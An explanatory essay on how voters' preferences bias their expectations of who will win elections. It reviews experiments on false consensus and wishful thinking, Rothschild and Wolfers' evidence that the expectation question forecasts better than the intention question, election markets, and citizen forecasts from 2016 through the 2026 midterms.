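Once voters have seen published polls, their own preferences and those of their friends should barely change their forecasts. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts your candidate at 48 percent, and you and all ten of your friends support that candidate. Adding your eleven votes to the poll's 480 gives 491 out of 1,011, or 48.6 percent, so you should still expect to lose. Voters who have seen the polls and reason this way will disagree with the other side about who will win only when the race is extremely close or there are reasons to think the polls are wrong.

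This is why the gap that Delavande and Manski found in the middle of heavily polled campaigns is hard to reconcile with the rational version of the argument. They point out that many studies of false consensus concern subjects with little or no public information, where people have an understandable reason to generalize from themselves. Voters in a presidential race have plenty of public information. Ignorance of the polls can't be the whole explanation either, since Babad found that the bias shrank only slightly among voters who knew the latest figures.

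Defenders of the inferential view can reply that people have the information but fail to use it. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) tested this in *The False Consensus Effect* with 128 students in Bonn. Each student in a group of four could choose to start a lottery that took 2 euros from every member of the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. The students then guessed how many of the twelve people in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right.

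Some students saw how many people in their own group had chosen a lottery. They gave their own choice less weight than other people's, the reverse of a false consensus effect. Others saw only their own winnings, from which they could have worked out the same number. For example, a student who had chosen a lottery and received 16 euros could tell that exactly one other member had done so. In these groups, the students who had chosen a lottery consistently guessed higher than those who had not. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the cause was poor information processing, not egocentricity. Wishing is also an unlikely cause, because the other groups' choices did not affect a student's lottery winnings.

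Polls are public, but voters still have to find them, remember them and recognize that they are better evidence than a conversation at work. The Bonn result makes it plausible that many voters don't. This explanation fits less well with the people in Babad's study who could report the poll figures but whose predictions still leaned toward their favorite. To account for them, the inferential view has to assume that they distrusted the polls or expected opinion to shift before election day, and that opposing supporters did so in opposite directions. These assumptions could be true, but they make the view similar to the wishful thinking explanation it was meant to replace.

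Paying people for accuracy is a weaker test, because a bonus may do little to change a sincere forecast, whether people base it on what they see among their friends or on hope. In a game show study by the psychologist Mullen, recounted by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, contestants who knew an answer overestimated how many other people knew it, even though accurate guesses paid well. They had no obvious reason to hope that the answer was widely known, so a bias can persist despite payment without being wishful. Soccer betting is harder to explain by inference alone. In *Wishful Thinking* (1991), Babad and Katz report that Israeli fans bet in line with their loyalties and against their financial interest, and that telling fans to be objective did not reduce the bias in their predictions.

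### Stakes assigned at random

Voters' preferences are tied to their friends, news sources and beliefs, so it is hard to isolate the effect of wanting a candidate to win. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random what each person has reason to want. For example, a coin toss can determine whether a person has reason to hope for red beads without giving them any information about how many red beads are in a jar.

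In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-colored grid or a jar of beads in two colors and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colors at random. The estimates were no higher when that color would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss. But these displays leave little room for interpretation, and perhaps wishes affect estimates only when the evidence is ambiguous.

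Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007), in *Predicting World Cup results*, asked people to estimate soccer teams' chances in upcoming matches at the 2002 and 2006 tournaments. Each participant would receive money if one randomly chosen team won its match. Participants gave that team a better chance than did those whose money depended on its opponent. This looks like wishful thinking, and differences in friends or knowledge can't explain it because the teams were assigned at random.

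The researchers then repeated the study without the money, telling participants only that one of the teams was "of special interest". Participants again rated that team's chances higher than did people who were told this about the opponent, and the effect was very similar in size. Bar-Hillel and colleagues concluded that the money may have worked merely by drawing attention to a team. Someone with a bet on Brazil may concentrate on Brazil and so think of more ways for it to win.

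They acknowledge that their conclusion rests on parsimony. Two effects of the same size can have different causes, and some participants may have taken "of special interest" as a hint that the experimenter knew something about the team. A small prize is also a poor substitute for years of loyalty to a party.

Attention could still contribute to the gap in elections. Obama's supporters in 2008 probably spent more time thinking about how he could win than about how McCain could. That would have raised their estimate of his chances even if they had seen the same polls as McCain's supporters and had friends whose politics were equally mixed. Their preference would have affected their estimate through what they thought about, rather than through a wish acting directly on belief or an inference from what they knew about other voters.

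## Why asking who will win can forecast better than asking how people will vote

When asked who will win, people lean toward the candidate they support. Supporters of opposing candidates lean in opposite directions, so averaging everyone's answers may remove much of the bias while keeping what people know about the race. Rothschild and Wolfers tested this by comparing the intention and expectation questions in surveys that asked the same people both, so differences between samples could not affect the result.

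Their main data came from the American National Election Study, which usually interviewed people about a month before the election. The data covered 345 state contests in ten presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. The candidate most respondents expected to carry the state did so in 279 contests (81 percent), while the candidate most intended to vote for won 239 (69 percent). An even split counted as half right. The two measures differed in 76 contests, and the candidate respondents expected to win won 58 of them.

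Small samples were a bigger problem than people misreporting their intentions or later changing their minds. The average state sample had just 38 people, whose votes could easily differ from the state's even if everyone reported them accurately. When the survey asked people after the election how they had voted, even those answers pointed to the state's winner only 70 percent of the time.

The expectation question draws on more than those 38 votes. In Rothschild and Wolfers's simpler model, each answer rests on an informal poll of eleven people, though naming a winner conveys only part of what that poll shows, since it leaves out the expected margin. In a close race with n respondents, the typical sampling error in the estimated vote share is

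intention question: 0.5 / √n

expectation question: 0.15 × √(2π) × 0.5 / √n ≈ 0.19 / √n.

With 38 respondents, the standard error is about 8 points for intentions and 3 for expectations. One answer about who will win is therefore about as informative as seven answers about how people will vote, provided that respondents' errors are independent.

### From expectations to vote shares

If 65 percent of people expect a candidate to win, the candidate will not usually get 65 percent of the vote. Rothschild and Wolfers convert expectations into a two-party vote share by inverting the curve they had fitted to individual answers:

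vote share = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(share expecting a win).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 0.385 for a share of 0.65, so the forecast is 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.385, or about 56 percent of the vote.

Rothschild and Wolfers tested the converted forecasts on the 311 contests before 2008. The root mean squared error was 0.089 (8.9 points of vote share), compared with 0.151 when they used the percentage intending to vote for a candidate as the forecast. Much of that difference came from using small polls without adjustment. If 70 percent of a tiny sample backs one candidate, the best guess is a much closer race. They therefore corrected both forecasts for the survey's average lean toward Democrats and moved them toward the average result, moving them further when the sample was smaller.

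After this adjustment, the errors were 0.060 for expectations and 0.076 for intentions. The reported correlations with the results imply that guessing the average Democratic share every time would have given an error of about 0.094. The adjusted intention polls were only modestly better than that guess, while expectations cut its error by about a third. The best weighted average of the two forecasts put about 90 percent of the weight on expectations. Intentions added little, probably because people already take their own vote into account when they judge who will win.

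### When the biases cancel

Suppose that a race is tied, that a fraction a of candidate A's supporters expect A to win, and that a fraction b of B's supporters expect B to win. The share of all voters who expect A to win is then

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

Wishful thinking skews the forecast only when it is stronger on one side than the other. In a tied race between A and B, if 75 percent of each side's supporters expect their own candidate to win, half of all voters expect A to win, and the forecast is correctly 50 percent. If 80 percent of A's supporters but only 60 percent of B's expect their own candidate to win, then 60 percent of all voters expect A to win, and the formula wrongly gives A about 54 percent of the vote.

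A real campaign produced almost the same pattern. In August 2012, Gallup (2012) found that Barack Obama's supporters expected him to win by 86 to 9 percent, while Mitt Romney's supporters expected Romney to win by only 65 to 28. With the undecided left out, those answers from an evenly divided electorate would again give Obama about 54 percent. He got about 52 percent of the two-party vote. His supporters' greater confidence made the forecast too favorable to him, but it also correctly indicated that he would win.

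A difference in confidence between the two sides' supporters can therefore reflect bias or information. When a candidate is ahead, that candidate's supporters have better reason to expect a win than the other side does. A forecaster who assumed that both sides were equally biased and removed the difference would discard some of the best evidence in the survey.

Wishful thinking makes expectations less informative even when it is equally strong among both candidates' supporters. If everyone expected their own candidate to win, the share expecting a Democratic win would equal the share intending to vote Democratic, and asking who will win would add nothing. That question has forecast better than asking the same respondents how they will vote, which is evidence that expectations reflect more than wishes. This doesn't show that expectations are free of wishful thinking, because biased answers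 can still contain information.

Rothschild and Wolfers also tried forecasting from supporters of one party alone, where opposite biases can't cancel. They estimated each side's average bias across elections and subtracted it. Democratic supporters' answers had overstated the share of the population expecting a Democratic win by about 20 points, while Republican supporters' answers had understated it by about 11. The one-party samples averaged 19 people, half the size of the full ones, but still gave smaller errors than everyone's voting intentions:

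| Respondents whose expectations made the forecast | Contests | Error from their expectations | Error from the full sample's intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters only | 306 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Republican supporters only | 307 | 0.062 | 0.071 |

The gain for Democratic supporters was only weakly significant. In these comparisons, intentions also contained some information that expectations lacked. The best combination of the two gave expectations about 60 percent of the weight when they came from Democrats and 70 percent when they came from Republicans.

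Voters' expectations can be useful for forecasting despite wishful thinking because partisans' confidence rises and falls with their candidate's real chances, so a forecaster can subtract a constant bias. But the forecaster needs past elections to estimate that bias. If one party becomes unusually hopeful this year, perhaps because it distrusts the polls, a correction based on past elections will be wrong.

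### Shared mistakes, larger polls and early polls

Adding respondents doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. In 1980, when Ronald Reagan comfortably beat Jimmy Carter, forecasts based on who people expected to win were correct in only 58 percent of the states surveyed, and forecasts based on how people said they would vote were correct in 41 percent. Whatever misled people that year affected many states at once.

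Rothschild and Wolfers left the 2008 election out of their estimates to test their method on it. Across 34 states, the error was 0.085 for expectations and 0.094 for intentions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasts from both questions picked the correct winner in 76.5 percent of the states. These results support the expectation question less strongly than those from earlier elections, although a modest improvement is hard to detect with only one election.

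The small state samples also favor expectations, since intention polls improve greatly as sampling error falls. To look beyond them, Rothschild and Wolfers collected polls from archives in several countries, most with around 1,000 respondents. Expectations still did better in the last 180 days before an election, but worse in earlier polls. Australia had a large influence on these results, as removing it from their published figures shows:

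| Days before the election | Polls | Expectations right | Intentions right | Expectations right, without Australia | Intentions right, without Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 338 | 83.4% | 75.7% | 83% | 80% |
| 91–180 | 91 | 73.6% | 56.0% | 76% | 63% |
| More than 180 | 205 | 47.8% | 62.9% | 65% | 61% |

The poor early record comes entirely from 86 Australian polls about two elections, so it is weak evidence that expectations generally fail long before an election. But Australia also accounts for more than half of expectations' advantage in the last 90 days. With ordinary sample sizes, asking who will win shortly before an election may therefore be only slightly better at picking the winner than asking how people will vote.

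Expectations can be more useful when voting intentions are volatile. During the contest for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, Romney trailed Donald Trump, Rick Perry, Herman Cain, Newt Gingrich and Rick Santorum at different times in intention polls, while respondents to expectation polls consistently named Romney as the likely nominee. A Republican who preferred Cain, for example, could still doubt that he would win the nomination.

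### Election markets

In an election market, people trade contracts whose value depends on the result, and the price serves as a forecast. Rothschild and Wolfers suggest that these markets forecast well partly because they draw out traders' expectations rather than their voting intentions. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross found that traders, like survey respondents, were biased toward the candidates they preferred.

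A survey counts every answer equally, so one party's hopeful supporters can shift the total. In a market, however, a trader who thinks these supporters have pushed a price too high can profit by selling, and can keep selling until their money runs out. A minority of less biased traders can therefore correct the price even if the supporters don't change their minds. This matters because Babad's payment experiment suggests that a financial incentive may do little to remove the bias from a person's own forecast.

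Surveys asking who will win have nevertheless been about as accurate as prediction markets. *Citizen forecasts*, from the election-forecasting project PollyVote, summarizes a comparison by PollyVote researcher Andreas Graefe. In the last 100 days before the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012, vote-share forecasts from these surveys had 51 percent less error than polls of voting intention and 6 percent less than prediction markets. The difference from markets is too small, across only seven elections, to conclude that surveys are better, but it suggests that forecasters can get much of the benefit of a market without having people bet.

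### Citizen forecasts from 2016 to 2024

Trump's victory in 2016 exposed a serious weakness in asking people who will win. Fisher (2020) reports that 56 percent of Americans in a New York Times/CBS News poll expected Hillary Clinton to win and 33 percent expected Trump. Clinton did win the most votes nationally, but she lost in the Electoral College, which chooses the president state by state. Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck predicted the states separately in *Using citizen forecasts we predict that with 362 electoral votes, Hillary Clinton*, but still gave her 130 more electoral votes than the 232 attached to the states she carried.

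In 2020, when Joe Biden beat Trump, surveys differed on whom people expected to win. In YouGov's final figures, also reported by Fisher, 40 percent expected Biden to win, 39 percent expected Trump to win, and 21 percent were unsure. *Most Americans Still Believe Trump Will Win*, Catron's article for the conservative American Spectator, quoted a Gallup poll in which 56 percent expected Trump to win and 40 percent expected Biden to win.

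Despite these misses, citizen forecasts estimated the national vote well. Graefe reports in *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* that their error averaged 1.2 points over the last 100 days before the elections from 2004 to 2020, lower than that of any other PollyVote component. Averaging all the components reduced the error to 0.8 points.

On October 8, 2024, PollyVote's citizen component forecast 50.5 percent of the two-party vote for Trump and 49.5 percent for Kamala Harris. Harris's share was 51.5 percent in the polling averages, 51.0 percent on Polymarket and 53.4 percent on the Iowa Electronic Markets. Trump won, and Harris finished with about 49.2 percent, so the citizen forecast missed by about a quarter of a point.

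Other citizen forecasts that autumn appeared to show the opposite. Debra Leiter and Michael Lewis-Beck ran a series of surveys for Sabato's Crystal Ball, the University of Virginia's election newsletter, and published the last results in *Citizen Forecasting of the 2024 Presidential Election* on October 23. Jackson (2024), in *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for*, reports that 55 percent expected Harris to win and 42 percent Trump, and that the researchers forecast a Harris victory.

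Much of the conflict disappears once both forecasts are on the same scale. PollyVote converts expectations into votes with an equation that Graefe first estimated from 217 surveys:

V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E.

V is the two-party vote percentage for the party holding the presidency, and E is the proportion expecting that party to win, among people who name one of the two main parties. The equation would forecast a popular-vote win for Harris, the incumbent party's candidate, only if at least 54 percent expected her to win, because people have tended to expect incumbents to win more often than their vote would justify. PollyVote's forecast of 49.5 percent for Harris leaned toward Trump, even though it corresponds to about 51 percent expecting her to win.

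The same equation can convert the Crystal Ball figures and two other polls. HarrisX asked voters in October to choose which candidate was more likely to win. In Civiqs' *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly* (2024), voters could say they were unsure, and 13 percent did.

| Survey | Expected Harris | Expected Trump | Harris's share of those naming either | Forecast of Harris's vote |
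|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Ball | 55% | 42% | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| HarrisX | 53% | 47% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| Civiqs | 45% | 42% | 51.7% | 49.6% |

In all three surveys, more people expected Harris to win than Trump, which was wrong, yet the vote shares implied by those expectations were within about 1.2 points of the national result. That accuracy was fairly easy to achieve in 2024. The equation turns a ten-point change in expectations into only 1.6 points of vote share, which keeps its forecasts near an even split, and guessing a tie would have missed by less than a point.

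A more direct attempt to forecast the Electoral College went badly. NPR Illinois' *Your 'Citizen Forecast' calls the presidential race for* describes a University of Illinois Springfield survey of 2,000 Americans in late September and early October. The median respondent predicted 272 electoral votes for Harris, just above the 270 needed to win. Among people the researchers had reminded of the 2020 result, the median was 292. A state-by-state count, based on who respondents expected to win their own state, gave her 305, including the votes of Arkansas, a safely Republican state. She won 226. The state-by-state count is the closest of these methods to Rothschild and Wolfers's, but a national sample of 2,000 includes very few people from any small state.

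### A rule about majorities

Jackson also quotes a striking historical claim from the Crystal Ball summary. It says that in every presidential election since 1956, whenever more than half of respondents had expected a candidate to win, that candidate had won. Rothschild and Wolfers's national figures seem to contradict it three times:

| Election | Expected the eventual winner | Expected the loser |
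|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 45.0% (John Kennedy) | 55.0% (Richard Nixon) |
| 1980 | 46.3% (Reagan) | 53.7% (Carter) |
| 2000 | 47.4% (George W. Bush) | 52.6% (Al Gore) |

These percentages leave out people who named neither main candidate, so the claim could still be literally true if it counts everyone. Nixon's 55 percent would fall below half if roughly 9 percent of all respondents had named someone else or no one. The figure is about 7 percent for Carter and about 5 percent for Gore. But Leiter and Lewis-Beck's own 2023 article for the Center for Politics lists 1960 and 1980 as elections the majority got wrong. At best, then, the rule counts those years as having no majority forecast, which makes the record look better than it was.

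The rule also depends on which surveys count. In both the 2016 New York Times/CBS News poll and the 2020 Gallup poll, 56 percent of respondents expected the eventual loser to win. In 2024, a majority in the Crystal Ball's own survey expected Harris to win, and she lost. A majority expectation is useful evidence about who will win, but a bare majority in a close race has never been conclusive.

### The 2026 midterms

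Early in the 2026 campaign, more Americans expected Democrats to win than expected Republicans to. In February, YouGov found that 43 percent thought Democrats were most likely to win the most votes, while 27 percent thought Republicans were. In May, Verasight's *How Americans saw the 2026 midterms shaping up* (2026) found that 39.3 percent expected Democrats to win the most House seats and 35.0 percent expected Republicans to. About a quarter were unsure about each chamber of Congress.

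The smaller lead in May does not necessarily mean that Democrats' prospects had worsened, because one survey asked about votes and the other about seats. Democrats also led YouGov's February poll of voting intention, so expectations and voting intentions favored the same party.
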